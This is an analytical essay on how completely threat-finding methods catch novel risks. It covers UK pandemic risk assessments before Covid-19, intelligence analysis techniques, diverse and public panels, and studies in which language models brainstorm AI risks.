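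New ways of misusing AI don't pass through any such gate. Someone who turns a colleague's photographs into nude pictures doesn't register the plan first, and has good reason to hide it. Even a system's developer may not know about a new kind of malfunction until it happens. There is therefore no official list of candidate threats to search, or to check the results against afterwards. The 71% and 76% figures can't be used to estimate what share of AI threats a scan would find, because they measure how well people pick the important items once they know what is coming. With novel AI threats, learning that a threat exists is harder than judging its importance.

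Devices and software would be a better comparison for AI threats than medicines, because their signals are more scattered. The Spanish network found about two-thirds of its technologies through the press, PubMed and industry. But neither the Spanish nor the Singaporean audit counted misses, so they don't show how far recall falls when scanners have no central file.

Governments get some notice of AI systems themselves, because developers test and announce them. A government could hold regular confidential meetings with AI companies about models in development, much as the Swedish team does with drug makers, and require them to register new capabilities before release. It would then hear earlier about, for example, a model that can imitate a voice from a few seconds of audio. It would still have to imagine someone using the model to impersonate a grandchild in trouble, because the developer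 has no such use to declare.

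## What have national risk assessments and intelligence methods missed?

Officials who list the emergencies that might strike a country can't check their work against a regulator's files, as scanners of new medicines can. Because the worst emergencies are rare, officials may wait decades to learn whether an entry was right. The British government has kept such a list since 2005. From then until just before the Covid-19 pandemic, officials consistently described pandemic influenza as the most significant civil emergency risk facing the country, but Covid-19 is caused by a coronavirus. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, examines how this happened. The Inquiry has also released pages from the classified assessments, so outsiders can read what officials wrote at the time as well as what they later remembered.

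### One scenario for each risk

The Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat coordinated a National Risk Assessment that looked five years ahead. In 2019 it merged this with a longer-range security assessment. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, officials first consulted departments, scientists, intelligence agencies and industry about anything that could plausibly happen within two years and do serious harm. The 2019 list had more than 130 risks. Each went to one department, which wrote a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of the risk.

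Analysts then estimated the likelihood of that scenario in the next year and put the estimate in one of five bands. They scored its impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions, such as human welfare and economic damage, and combined the scores into one. After independent experts challenged the results, each risk became a single point on a chart of likelihood against impact.

The Cabinet Office (2024) explained in an assessment from about 2016 that departments were also supposed to spot new risks within their own fields. This may leave nobody looking for a threat that falls between two fields. A government review in 2022, which the Inquiry quotes, found that novel crises often don't fit neatly into one department and that departments are sometimes reluctant to take responsibility for them.

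Relying on a single scenario causes a less obvious problem, which the Academy calls masking cumulative risk. Suppose ten viruses each have a 0.3% chance of causing a pandemic in a given year. An analyst who looks at only one of them will see a remote possibility, but the chance that at least one causes a pandemic that year is about 3%, which was also the government's estimate for pandemic influenza.

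### How influenza came to stand for every pandemic

Before Covid-19, the assessments had only two scenarios for human infectious disease: an influenza pandemic and a small outbreak of some other emerging disease. The Inquiry collected the planning figures for both.

| Assessment | Influenza: deaths | Influenza: other casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: other casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
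| 2014 | 750,000 | Half the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 30 million | 101–1,000 | 2,000–10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 32.8 million | 200 | 2,000 |

The 2016 entry on emerging diseases came quite close. It said that more than 30 new diseases had appeared in 30 years, mostly from animals, and that another was highly likely to arise abroad. It described SARS, a respiratory disease that had infected over 8,000 people worldwide, and mentioned MERS, Ebola and Zika. But it forecast cases only among returning travellers, their close contacts and hospital staff, and called a wider threat to Britain through sustained spread "unlikely". The Cabinet Office gave this entry a low confidence rating because the body of knowledge behind it was relatively small, and gave the influenza entry a high one.

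The Inquiry traced the scenarios to advice that the health department's Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens gave in February 2013. The committee considered an outbreak of a new disease likely, but warned that it could not yet estimate likelihood or impact beyond that. The department nevertheless based its scenario solely on SARS and arrived at a figure of a few hundred deaths. That figure determined the risk's position on the chart, and the committee's warning did not affect it.

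Officials based the likelihood of pandemic influenza on history. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, they told him the chance of a pandemic was 3% a year because there had been three in the twentieth century. That is a reasonable starting point for influenza, but as an estimate for pandemics in general it leaves out HIV. *Introduction and principles (UK wide)* (2026), the opening of the UK government's new pandemic strategy, treats HIV as a major pandemic. Counting past cases also gives a likelihood of zero for any kind of event that has not happened yet.

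The two scenarios also differed in what they assumed officials would do. For the influenza scenario, planners assumed that nothing would slow the disease, so they concentrated on coping with mass illness and death. In the emerging-disease scenario of 2019, basic contact tracing brought the outbreak under control. Neither scenario covered a disease like Covid-19, which had the scale of the influenza scenario but called for the tracing and isolation of the emerging-disease one. Emma Reed, an official whose job included pandemic preparedness, told the Inquiry that nobody had discussed quarantine or "track and trace" with her.

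Planners wrongly assumed that a plan for influenza would work for any other disease on that scale. Their decision to put influenza first was reasonable, since experts across the Western world advised that it was the greatest large-scale health threat, and the Inquiry agrees that it still is.

### Not imagined, badly represented or not acted on?

Several witnesses and government departments told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. The Inquiry disagreed, because SARS and MERS had made a pandemic-scale coronavirus outbreak foreseeable. Almost any event looks foreseeable in hindsight, but the 2016 entry supports the Inquiry's conclusion. In it, officials cited SARS and MERS, predicted that another new disease would emerge and considered whether it might spread widely in Britain.

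Covid-19 counts as an omission under strict matching, because no scenario described a new virus other than influenza spreading through the whole population. Under lenient matching, officials foresaw it, because "emerging infectious diseases" covers it. Strict matching is more useful here, since planners relied on the scenario to estimate how many tests, tracers and hospital beds they might need.

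The main failure was therefore that officials, who had already found the threat, chose one small outbreak to represent all emerging diseases and one virus to represent all pandemics. A wider search for new threats would probably not have helped. Somebody needed to ask what would happen if the next disease spread more easily than SARS, and then add a second scenario to the chart.

The government also failed to act on risks that the assessments listed. From 2008 to 2019 the assessments repeatedly referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for this plan but never received it, and doubts that it existed. It obtained only interim plans by individual health agencies, for SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2014. For influenza, the government had planned how to cope with deaths rather than how to prevent them. Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime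 minister in 2013 that the assessment had too little influence on decisions about prevention, and repeated the point twice the following year.

This makes it hard to say how much a coronavirus scenario would have changed the plan. Covid-19 killed over 200,000 people in the UK, well below the 750,000 deaths in the influenza scenario, so planners had already considered a deadlier pandemic. If they had added a coronavirus but still assumed that nothing would slow it, they might have ended up with the same plan. A scenario that required them to contain a fast-spreading disease would have been more likely to reveal the lack of testing and tracing capacity.

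The assessments also gave too little attention to the harm that the response itself could do. In April 2022 a government board on pandemic preparedness found that they still contained no full assessment of the risks of measures such as lockdowns. It noted that lockdown partly accounted for a 25% fall in national output between February and April 2020. The assessments dealt mainly with one emergency at a time, and an analyst who considers only what a virus does to people may overlook the effects of closing schools and businesses. Patrick Vallance, Walport's successor, had warned in July 2019 that the method did not capture connections between risks well enough.

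### What the reviews changed

In January 2021 the government asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to carry out the first external review of the method. The Academy consulted more than 130 people who worked with the assessment and collected 17 case studies, many from industry. It reviewed only the procedure, so it did not calculate what share of past emergencies earlier editions had missed.

Most of the Academy's 13 recommendations would change which threats get onto the list or how officials describe them. They include writing a range of scenarios for each risk, giving less weight to likelihood, and setting up a proper system for identifying emerging risks. The Academy also wanted the government to review the document's secrecy, because outside experts can't point out omissions from a list they aren't allowed to read.

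The UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) has released pages of the next edition, which replaced the influenza scenario with a pandemic of unspecified cause and route of transmission. Half the population falls ill, and of those people 4% need hospital care and 2.5% die, or about 840,000 deaths. A new coronavirus is one of three variations, along with an enterovirus and a sexually transmitted infection. The entry for smaller outbreaks now includes a warning that failure to contain one could lead to a pandemic, a connection that planners had previously neglected. But in the smaller-outbreak scenario, infected people show symptoms before or as soon as they can infect others, which makes containment much easier than it was with Covid-19.

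By 2026 the government was planning for five main routes of transmission: respiratory, oral, touch, blood or sexual contact, and carriers such as mosquitoes. Its largest pandemic exercise, Pegasus, deliberately used a scenario unlike previous pandemics. But the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report from July, shows that each risk still has one reasonable worst case and is still given to a lead department, a system the Inquiry wanted to abolish for emergencies that affect the whole country.

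The public edition of the list rates the likelihood of a pandemic at 5–25% over five years. That is consistent with the 3% annual chance that Hancock heard in 2018, which amounts to about 14% over five years.

Several recent additions to the list followed real events. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) links a new entry for "digital resilience failure" to the worldwide computer outage of July 2024, and a new entry for cyberattacks on water systems to reported attacks on that sector. Learning from incidents is sensible, but it leaves open what earlier editions had in place of these entries. Someone could check, under strict and lenient matching, whether each major emergency since 2005 was included in the most recent edition before it happened. That would give the recall figure that the Academy's review did not attempt, at least for the kinds of emergency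 that have happened.

### Do formal techniques help intelligence analysts?

Intelligence agencies have tried to correct the habits of mind that can lead analysts to settle on one scenario. After American agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, they made much more use of structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for examining a problem. In one of these, the key assumptions check, analysts write down what their conclusion depends on, weigh the evidence for each assumption and consider what follows if it is wrong. Analysts checking the British entry on emerging diseases this way would have asked why the next disease should spread no further than SARS.

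It is a plausible remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2016 study for the research institute RAND, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce found that no agency they asked routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. The few earlier tests had mixed results. In a 2000 study, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in another. Research on devil's advocates, people whose job is to argue against the group's view, found that they sometimes made the group more confident in that view.

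Artner and colleagues also read 63 intelligence papers, and 18 of them visibly used or mentioned a structured technique.

| Papers | Number read | Used or mentioned a technique |
|---|---|---|
| CIA assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council papers, July 2014 | 14 | 4 |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

The papers that used the techniques generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. An analyst who describes four possible futures is less likely to miss the real one than an analyst who describes only one. But Artner and colleagues did not check which futures came about, and they meant the study to illustrate how a larger review might work. Analysts may also have chosen the techniques for subjects where they already saw several possibilities.

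Experimenters have paid the most attention to analysis of competing hypotheses, a technique that several intelligence agencies teach. The analyst draws a table with a column for each possible explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, marks where they conflict, and prefers the explanation with the least evidence against it. The technique is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek support for what one already believes.

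*The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the technique on 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, most of them fairly new to the job. Half were randomly assigned to a half-day of training in the technique, and the rest received none. Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 pieces of evidence, such as the language he spoke. The analysts knew how common each characteristic was in each tribe and what share of the population each tribe made up. The right answer was the Conda, the most likely tribe given these figures, with a probability of 46%.

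| Result | Trained in the technique | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used all 12 pieces of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Consistent in their final conclusion | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The training made analysts more thorough but no more accurate. The technique has no step for estimating how likely each explanation was to begin with, which probably explains why so few trained analysts considered the size of the tribes. Only five trained analysts relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, as the method requires. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) found that the trained group's probability estimates in the same experiment were less coherent and marginally less accurate than the untrained group's.

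Fifty people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, and real intelligence problems seldom come with exact percentages. A more serious limitation for studying omissions is that the instructions named all four possible answers, so it is unsurprising that nearly every analyst listed all four. The study measured how well people choose between given explanations. It did not test whether they can think of one that nobody has given them, which is what listing novel threats requires.

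Hardly anyone has tested whether structured techniques help analysts think of real possibilities they would otherwise miss. Dhami and colleagues describe two small studies, with 27 junior engineers, that counted the explanations people came up with. Those using analysis of competing hypotheses did not consistently produce more than those using either of two other techniques. A higher count would not have settled the question, because a longer list misses fewer real possibilities only if the extra entries include some. A useful experiment would give analysts the early evidence from a past surprise they don't know about, withhold the outcome, and record how often those using each technique list that outcome as a possibility.

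### Preparing without predicting

In 2005, Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, reported two experiments in which developing scenarios made people's predictions less accurate. Defenders of the method reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to show policy-makers several futures they may have to deal with, rather than to make predictions. Artner and colleagues compare intelligence analysts to football scouts, whose job is to help a coach beat the other team, not to predict the score.

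In *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) had experts score predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020, and found the predictions quite accurate overall. Audits like this measure the precision of the forecasts that were made. They don't measure how many developments nobody forecast, or whether armies that read the forecasts were better prepared.

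British officials make a similar case for their risk assessment. Katharine Hammond, who ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that it was unreasonable to plan for every possibility and that her staff lacked the capacity to write many pandemic scenarios. The system was meant to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly. The government still prepares for consequences that many emergencies share, such as disruption to essential services, and keeps stockpiles and expert teams for use in any of them.

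The argument holds for some capabilities, such as spare hospital beds, which are useful whatever the disease. But Covid-19 also required testing and contact tracing on a very large scale, and nobody had a reason to build these under an influenza plan that assumed the disease would not be contained. Planners derive shared consequences from the scenarios they consider, so if they omit a scenario, they may also omit the capabilities it would require.

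Auditors can also measure the recall of preparedness plans after an emergency, meaning the share of the capabilities responders needed that the plans had included. This check keeps the defence from being used to excuse any result. Exercises allow the same test without waiting for a disaster, provided that the people who wrote the plans don't choose the scenario.

The World Health Organization uses the term "Disease X" for a possible future pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, and the UK government made it the first of six "spotlight" risks in its 2026 guide. Unlike the "other" category at the end of a checklist, Disease X comes with an assumed scale and specific preparations. British planners assume that half the population falls ill, and they advise businesses to prepare for long staff absences and charities to prepare to help with vaccination.

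Disease X is no better evidence of foresight than an "other" category, though, because it describes no particular pathogen or way of spreading. It is useful for prompting preparations that don't depend on which disease appears, such as ways to develop vaccines and tests quickly.

Planners can also fall back on the familiar case when they fill in a placeholder. The Cabinet Office still bases its worst-case pandemic on a respiratory disease, since experts consider that the most likely kind. The five routes of transmission help to prevent this. Like the guidewords in a HAZOP, they make planners consider, for example, a disease that spreads by touch, even if nobody can think of one. They work because a new pathogen is likely to use at least one of the routes, whatever else is unusual about it. An entry for an unknown AI threat would only record that surprises are possible unless it had a similar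 set of routes by which harm could reach people, an estimate of the threat's scale, and somebody responsible for preparing.

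## Do diverse panels, the public or AI models name threats that one expert group misses?

The British government gave each risk to a single department, so each scenario largely reflected what one group of specialists knew. An obvious remedy is to ask more kinds of people. A chatbot company could ask teachers, social workers or ordinary users to list threats, or have a language model play those roles.

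### What a second list adds

People with different knowledge tend to leave out different threats. An engineer may know how a chatbot could leak its users' messages but never think of a lonely teenager who stops seeing friends, while a youth worker might think only of the teenager. Their combined list would include both threats, but would still miss any that neither of them thought of.

In an invented example, a chatbot poses 60 real threats, 30 technical and 30 social. Any team of engineers finds 60% of the technical threats and 10% of the social ones. For any team of social workers, these percentages are reversed. The teams work separately, and within each kind of threat, one team finding a threat doesn't change the chance that another team finds it.

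| Teams (invented example) | Technical threats found | Social threats found | Total out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team of engineers | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Two teams of engineers | 25 | 6 | 31 |
| One of engineers, one of social workers | 19 | 19 | 38 |

The social workers would find 21 threats on their own, the same number as the engineers. But they would add 17 threats to the first team's list, while a second team of engineers would add only 10. The number of threats a person would name that the others would miss is therefore a better reason to invite them than the total number they can name.

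Adding another list of threats can't lower recall, though it may lower precision. Even similar people can add a good deal to each other's lists. Each of the two English hospital teams, for example, found only about a third of the failures on the other's list. But two people with very different jobs may add little to each other's lists if both have just read the same report on AI risks.

### Writing before talking

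Most experiments have found that people produce more ideas working separately than in a group discussion, which is the usual way to pool knowledge. The advertising executive Alex Osborn, who popularised brainstorming in the 1950s, had claimed that people think of far more ideas in a group than alone. Psychologists tested this by comparing groups that talked with the same number of people working alone, whose lists they merged, counting duplicates once. In 1987 Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe reviewed 22 such experiments. The people working alone produced more ideas in 18 of them, and the other four, all with groups of two, found no difference.

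*Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, by Diehl and Stroebe, reports four experiments on why people produce fewer ideas in groups than alone. The main cause was having to take turns speaking, though group members might also leave the work to others or keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. In the decisive experiment, people sat in separate rooms and spoke their ideas into a microphone. Those who had to wait while a light showed that another member was talking produced fewer than half as many ideas as those who could speak whenever they liked, and no more than groups sitting together. While waiting, people may forget an idea, or rehearse it instead of thinking of the next one.

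These experiments counted ideas on social questions, and more ideas don't necessarily mean more real threats. But having people write their lists before they talk takes almost no extra effort. It also makes the lists more nearly independent, so their overlap better indicates how many threats are still missing.

Discussion is still useful afterwards, because someone who knows only half of a threat can't write it down alone. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, for example, the threat lay in a connection between the cooling systems and the electrical cables.

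### Does diversity beat ability?

An organiser with ten seats to fill may have to choose between the ten best specialists and a more mixed group. Supporters of the mixed group often cite a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, published in 2004. In their model, people look for the best solution to a problem, and each has a personal set of methods for improving on the current one. When one person gets stuck, the next takes over from that point. Hong and Page proved that a randomly chosen group will almost certainly do better than a group of the best individual performers, under these conditions:

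- The problem is hard enough that no individual always finds the best solution.
- Whatever inferior solution the group has reached, somebody in the pool of candidates can improve on it.
- The pool is large, and so are the groups drawn from it.

The best performers lose because they tend to use similar methods, so they get stuck in the same places.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem's conditions come close to assuming its conclusion. If somebody can always improve on the current solution, a large enough random group will include the people it needs and will never get stuck. A group of top performers drawn from a very large pool will consist almost entirely of copies of the single best performer, who is assumed to get stuck sometimes. On this view, the theorem reveals little about real panels, because it doesn't show whether they meet its conditions. In later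 simulations, Patrick Grim, Daniel Singer and colleagues found that the result depends on the type of problem, and that groups of top performers can do better when expertise on one problem carries over to similar ones.

The model also fits novel threats poorly. If a threat depends on a new capability, perhaps nobody in the pool knows of it, however varied the pool is. And in the model everyone recognises a better solution at once, whereas members of a real panel may dismiss an unusual threat.

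The case for mixed panels doesn't depend on the theorem. When a panel is listing threats, a newcomer helps if they name a real threat that the others missed, and experiments can measure how often that happens.

### Mixed teams in security analysis

Security researchers have barely begun experiments on how diversity affects risk analysis. Tuma and Van Der Lee (2022), in *The Role of Diversity in Cybersecurity Risk Analysis*, found no earlier empirical work on the question for technical systems and proposed a plan for such work. In practice, developers do most of the threat modelling, according to interviews that the Dutch cybersecurity centre NCSC (2025) conducted with organisations that use it.

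Evidence on expertise is limited. Tuma and colleagues compared STRIDE with its risk-first version, using 15 practitioners in four teams, and report that security expertise had only a slight effect on the quality of the results. If this is true more widely, a company could replace one of the security specialists on its panel with someone from customer support and lose little, but four teams are too few to establish that.

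Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, planned a more direct test. Half of the participating master's students would each apply STRIDE to the same diagram of a home monitoring system. The other half would rank a ready-made list of threats and suggest safeguards against the most urgent ones. The researchers would compare the results by gender, nationality and specialisation, and they expected women and men, for example, to do equally well. But equal scores would not show whether mixing people helps, because two groups that each find 20 threats could find the same 20 or entirely different ones.

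The plan is also to compare the types of threat that people report, which is more informative. Tuma and Mbaka note that in earlier studies experts covered the STRIDE categories fairly evenly, while non-experts reported a lot of tampering, denial of service and information disclosure. If non-experts generally do this, ten of them may still neglect spoofing and repudiation, however much they differ in nationality or gender. The planned participants were also all computer science students, so even a varied group would share much of their training.

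### What the public adds

Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* that existing taxonomies typically cater to practitioners and governments and often overlook the needs of the wider public. Several research groups have asked members of the public what harms they foresee.

In *Particip-AI*, Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 295 people in the United States, recruited for a balance of ethnic groups and ages. They read about an imaginary AI much like today's chatbots, and about a version from five to ten years later with expert knowledge and a connection to other devices. Each participant chose one task that the AI might change drastically, such as medical diagnosis, and described how people could be harmed if somebody misused the AI for that task, and if the AI did it badly.

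Specialists would recognize most of the answers. When asked about misuse, 16% of participants mentioned people losing money or income, 13% manipulation, 12% misinformation, 10% privacy or data security, and 6% human extinction. Mun and colleagues say the public's list complements experts' lists, though they acknowledge some overlap with a taxonomy that Solaiman and others had drawn up with experts. Their main example of what the public adds is distrust in institutions, which about 6% of participants raised, including one who feared "decreased trust in the medical professionals".

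Whether distrust in institutions is a new threat depends on how strictly threats are matched. Solaiman's taxonomy, as summarised in *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023), includes the category "trustworthiness and autonomy", so the experts had already covered this threat under lenient matching. Under strict matching, the participant may have added that patients stop believing their doctors after a hospital's AI gives wrong diagnoses.

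The way Mun and colleagues analysed the answers also makes rare ideas hard to see. Three researchers drew up categories from 80 responses, and GPT-4 sorted the rest. This is a sensible way to find common worries, but if one participant described an unusual way for an AI to injure someone, the published table would show it only as another case of "physical harm". Such an answer could be the most valuable one in the survey. The researchers have published all the responses, so someone could still compare each one with the expert taxonomies.

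Kieslich and colleagues asked for stories, which preserve more detail. They recruited 156 residents of the European Union, split equally between news consumers, technology developers and content creators, and their results cover 119. Each participant wrote about 300 words on how generative AI might harm the news environment in five years' time. The story had to include a setting, characters with motives, and events that lead to a harm. Such a story is close to a threat model, and an auditor could match it strictly. The best 10% of stories earned a £2 bonus, which gave participants a reason to be specific as well as imaginative.

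The three groups expected different harms, which supports asking all three. However, everyone first read a briefing on generative AI that listed inaccuracy, poor attribution of sources and bias among its limitations. Stories about these harms may come more from the briefing than from the participants' own experience. The developers were the closest to an expert group, and no panel of specialists in AI harms did the same task for comparison.

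Both studies show that members of the public can describe plausible harms, and that they emphasise different ones from specialists. Neither measures the share of real threats that the public found and experts missed. To measure that, researchers would need to give both groups the same task and amount of time, then have people who don't know who wrote each entry match the lists.

### Asking a language model

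*Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues, February 2026) reports a study in which experts, laypeople and a language model all did the same exercise, called the futures wheel. A participant starts with a technology, asks what would happen next, and then repeats the question twice, each time about the latest answers. The technologies were a chatbot companion, a soft toy that answers children's science questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an imagined app for arranging assisted dying.

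For the AI version, the researchers ran six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. They gave each copy a different attitude to AI: alarmed, sceptical, overwhelmed, curious, cautiously optimistic or enthusiastic. The copies did not see one another's answers. The model then separated the risks from the benefits, and a second model removed duplicates. For comparison, 24 experts and 24 laypeople each filled in a wheel alone, while another 18 of each could ask an AI for suggestions.

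| Who made the list | Risks listed per technology |
|---|---|
| Six copies of the model | 25–32 |
| Experts without AI | 7–17 |
| Laypeople without AI | 14–20 |
| Experts with AI suggestions | 23–32 |
| Laypeople with AI suggestions | 13–23 |

Fatigue doesn't limit how many risks a model can list, so the length of its list is not very informative. To assess quality, 170 experts rated the model's risks and another 120 rated the human-generated ones, without knowing where the risks came from. On a five-point scale, the model's risks averaged between 2.6 and 3.0 for novelty, depending on the technology. The human-generated risks mostly averaged between 1 and 2.3, but the raters considered them more likely and more severe.

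Different people rated the two sets, so some of the gap may come from differences between the raters. The raters were also judging whether they had heard of a risk before, and a risk can be new to a lawyer or a designer but already appear in published taxonomies.

Fröhling and colleagues then showed the model's lists of risks for the toy, the griefbot and the assisted-dying app to seven senior specialists and asked what was missing. One said they had never thought about a few of the risks in that way. But the specialists also added 19 risks to the model's 85. One asked what would happen if a child told the toy that somebody was hurting them, and whether the school or the police would find out. Others thought of children grieving when a company discontinues the toy, and of a grey market in drugs forming around the app.

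The model's entries tend to be much vaguer. One for the chatbot companion is "Social fragmentation undermines collective action", which leads to weakened stability in society. Almost any technology could contribute to that, and nobody could design a safeguard against it. The specialist's question about the toy identifies a person, an event and a failure, so the manufacturer could act on it. The copies had worked through more specific steps, but the final entries mostly give only the last one. Under strict matching, few of them would count as foresight.

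### A network of simulated stakeholders

In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (September 2026), Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia gave the simulated participants jobs instead of the moods used in the earlier study. The program starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, user and regulator. It asks the model, in each role, who else the system affects, then repeats the question for the new roles. This adds people such as parents and clinical pharmacists. Each simulated person lists risks and passes them to the people it is linked with, who then write their own.

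The program ranks the results by who raised them. One ranking favours roles with many links. Another favours roles that connect groups that otherwise have little contact, on the theory that people in these roles notice what none of the groups covers.

The test case was again a chatbot companion. In eight workshops, 45 AI practitioners had already named 244 risks for it without a starting list, and five AI ethics specialists rated these risks for novelty and other qualities. The researchers compared the network with a single prompt to a model and with Plurals, an existing program that simulates several people without a network. Both scores are out of five, and "quality" combines ratings such as plausibility and severity.

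| Set-up | Novelty | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 2.32 | 3.29 |
| Several simulated people, no network | 2.98 | 3.72 |
| Network, five fixed roles | 2.36 | 3.19 |
| Network, about 30 fixed roles | 3.12 | 3.73 |
| Network that adds its own roles | 3.48 | 3.99 |
| The same, but with random links | 3.22 | 3.78 |

*The four network rows use the ranking that favours connecting roles.*

The number of roles seems to matter more than how the simulated people are linked, which Zhou and colleagues emphasise. With only five roles, the network's output was barely more novel than a single prompt's. Letting the network add roles raised the score by 1.12 points, compared with 0.26 for replacing random links with the designed ones.

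A more serious limitation is that the novelty scores can't show that the network found threats the practitioners had missed. The researchers scored each system by matching its risks to those from the workshops and using the workshop risks' ratings, so a threat that no practitioner had thought of received no score. A high score therefore means that the network reproduced some of the practitioners' less obvious ideas, which is useful if no practitioners are available. The evaluation used only the 108 of 244 workshop risks that matched a risk from at least one system. The other 136 (56%) matched nothing, which shows that the systems missed many risks the practitioners had named.

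A threat didn't have to be new to get a high rating. The simulated parent warned that users may rely on the chatbot too much, at the expense of their social lives. This warning got the top novelty score, although Zhou and colleagues point out that earlier research had already documented the harm.

Their second experiment tested whether the network's list helps people think of risks. Forty young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, worked in 11 teams on a futures wheel. Five teams first read a report with some of the practitioners' risks, and six read one with the same number of the network's risks. The teams that read the network's risks listed an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for the other teams. Both groups averaged 5.2 immediate consequences, so the whole difference came from later consequences. The teams with the network's risks named more social, economic and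 environmental harms (5.6 against 2.4 per team) and slightly fewer privacy and security harms (1.0 against 1.5).

This is the better of the two experiments for judging whether AI can help a human panel, because it assigned teams at random and counted what people produced. But the result may depend on the particular risks in the two reports, and there were only 11 teams. No team worked without a report, so the network's list may have helped people or the practitioners' list may have hindered them. Nobody checked whether the additional risks were real, even though consequences three steps down a chain are the easiest to invent.

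### Is one model playing many people a diverse panel?

Prompting six copies of a model to take six different attitudes changes what they emphasize, but it gives none of them information that the others lack, because all six learned from the same text. Fröhling and colleagues found that the pessimistic copies listed mostly risks and the optimistic ones listed more benefits. Assigning jobs probably helps more, because "clinical pharmacist" prompts the model to use what it has learned about medicines. But that information also comes from text, so the model's answers won't include problems that pharmacists have seen but nobody has written about.

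Fröhling and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times for each technology, and the results suggest that the copies differ little. The division of risks between broad types, such as social, legal and economic, was more than 95% similar from run to run, and new risks and benefits had almost stopped appearing after about 20 runs. Someone who treated each run as a separate panel would conclude that the list was nearly complete.

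The model's output was incomplete because it included no environmental risks for any of the four technologies. One of the specialists soon thought of electronic waste from millions of discarded toys. Some of the other 18 additions may have appeared in runs that the specialists did not see, since they read only a representative list, but electronic waste appeared in none. The model had stopped producing new ideas, and more runs would not have revealed what was missing.

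Using several models may not help much. The researchers also tried GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.3. GPT-5 listed about 50% more consequences per run than GPT-4.1 mini, but all three models almost entirely omitted environmental effects. Models from two companies share this gap, perhaps because they were trained on similar text or because they had the same instructions. If the instructions are the cause, asking for environmental harms would probably fix it, but someone first has to notice the gap. Newer models may have fewer such gaps, though GPT-5 still had this one.

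In Zhou and colleagues' network, the simulated people also read one another's risks before writing their own. Taking turns doesn't hinder a computer program, so the network avoids the main problem that Diehl and Stroebe found. But because one simulated person may have got an idea from another, their agreement is not evidence that the list is complete.

Fröhling and colleagues acknowledge that models extend patterns in past text, so the risks they generate are new arrangements of what people have already anticipated rather than true "unknown unknowns". Models can still be useful, because people forget much of what others have anticipated and a model can remind them. A threat can also be a new combination of familiar parts. But AI systems have produced original results in mathematics, where a proof can be checked, so the limitation may not be permanent.

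Comparing a list of threats with what later happens is the equivalent of checking a proof. Language models suit this test because they have read nothing written after their training ended. Researchers could describe to a model an AI product released after that date, have it list threats, and match the list strictly against the incidents reported for that product. Human experts can't take this test fairly, since they can't forget what they have read in the news. The test would measure the share of reported harms that a model listed, which neither of the 2026 experiments did.

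### When an unusual threat goes to a vote

A diverse panel can name unusual threats and then discard them because too few members named them. Suppose ten people from ten different fields each list the same five familiar threats, plus one that only someone in their field would know. Together they name 15 threats. If the organisers keep only those that at least three people named, they are left with the five familiar threats, which any member could have listed alone.

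Asking people to rate each other's entries, rather than only counting who named them, helps only if the raters can judge an unfamiliar threat. The specialists in Fröhling and colleagues' study often disagreed about what belonged on the list. For the assisted-dying app, one accepted 58% of the model's risks as systemic, meaning that they could affect society as a whole, and another accepted 92%. Requiring both to agree would have removed at least 42% of the risks.

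Zhou and colleagues' two rankings show that the selection rule matters even when the ideas come from the same simulated people. Favouring roles that connect separate groups, rather than roles with the most links, raised the novelty score from 3.18 to 3.48 and lowered the quality score only slightly, from 4.05 to 3.99. The product manager, one of the roles with the most links, warned that the chatbot might not work with existing systems, which the raters found entirely unoriginal. A policy-maker, one of the connecting roles, warned that it might fail to recognise a user in crisis or call for help. The organiser of a human panel could similarly reserve places on the final list for threats from members whose knowledge nobody else shares.

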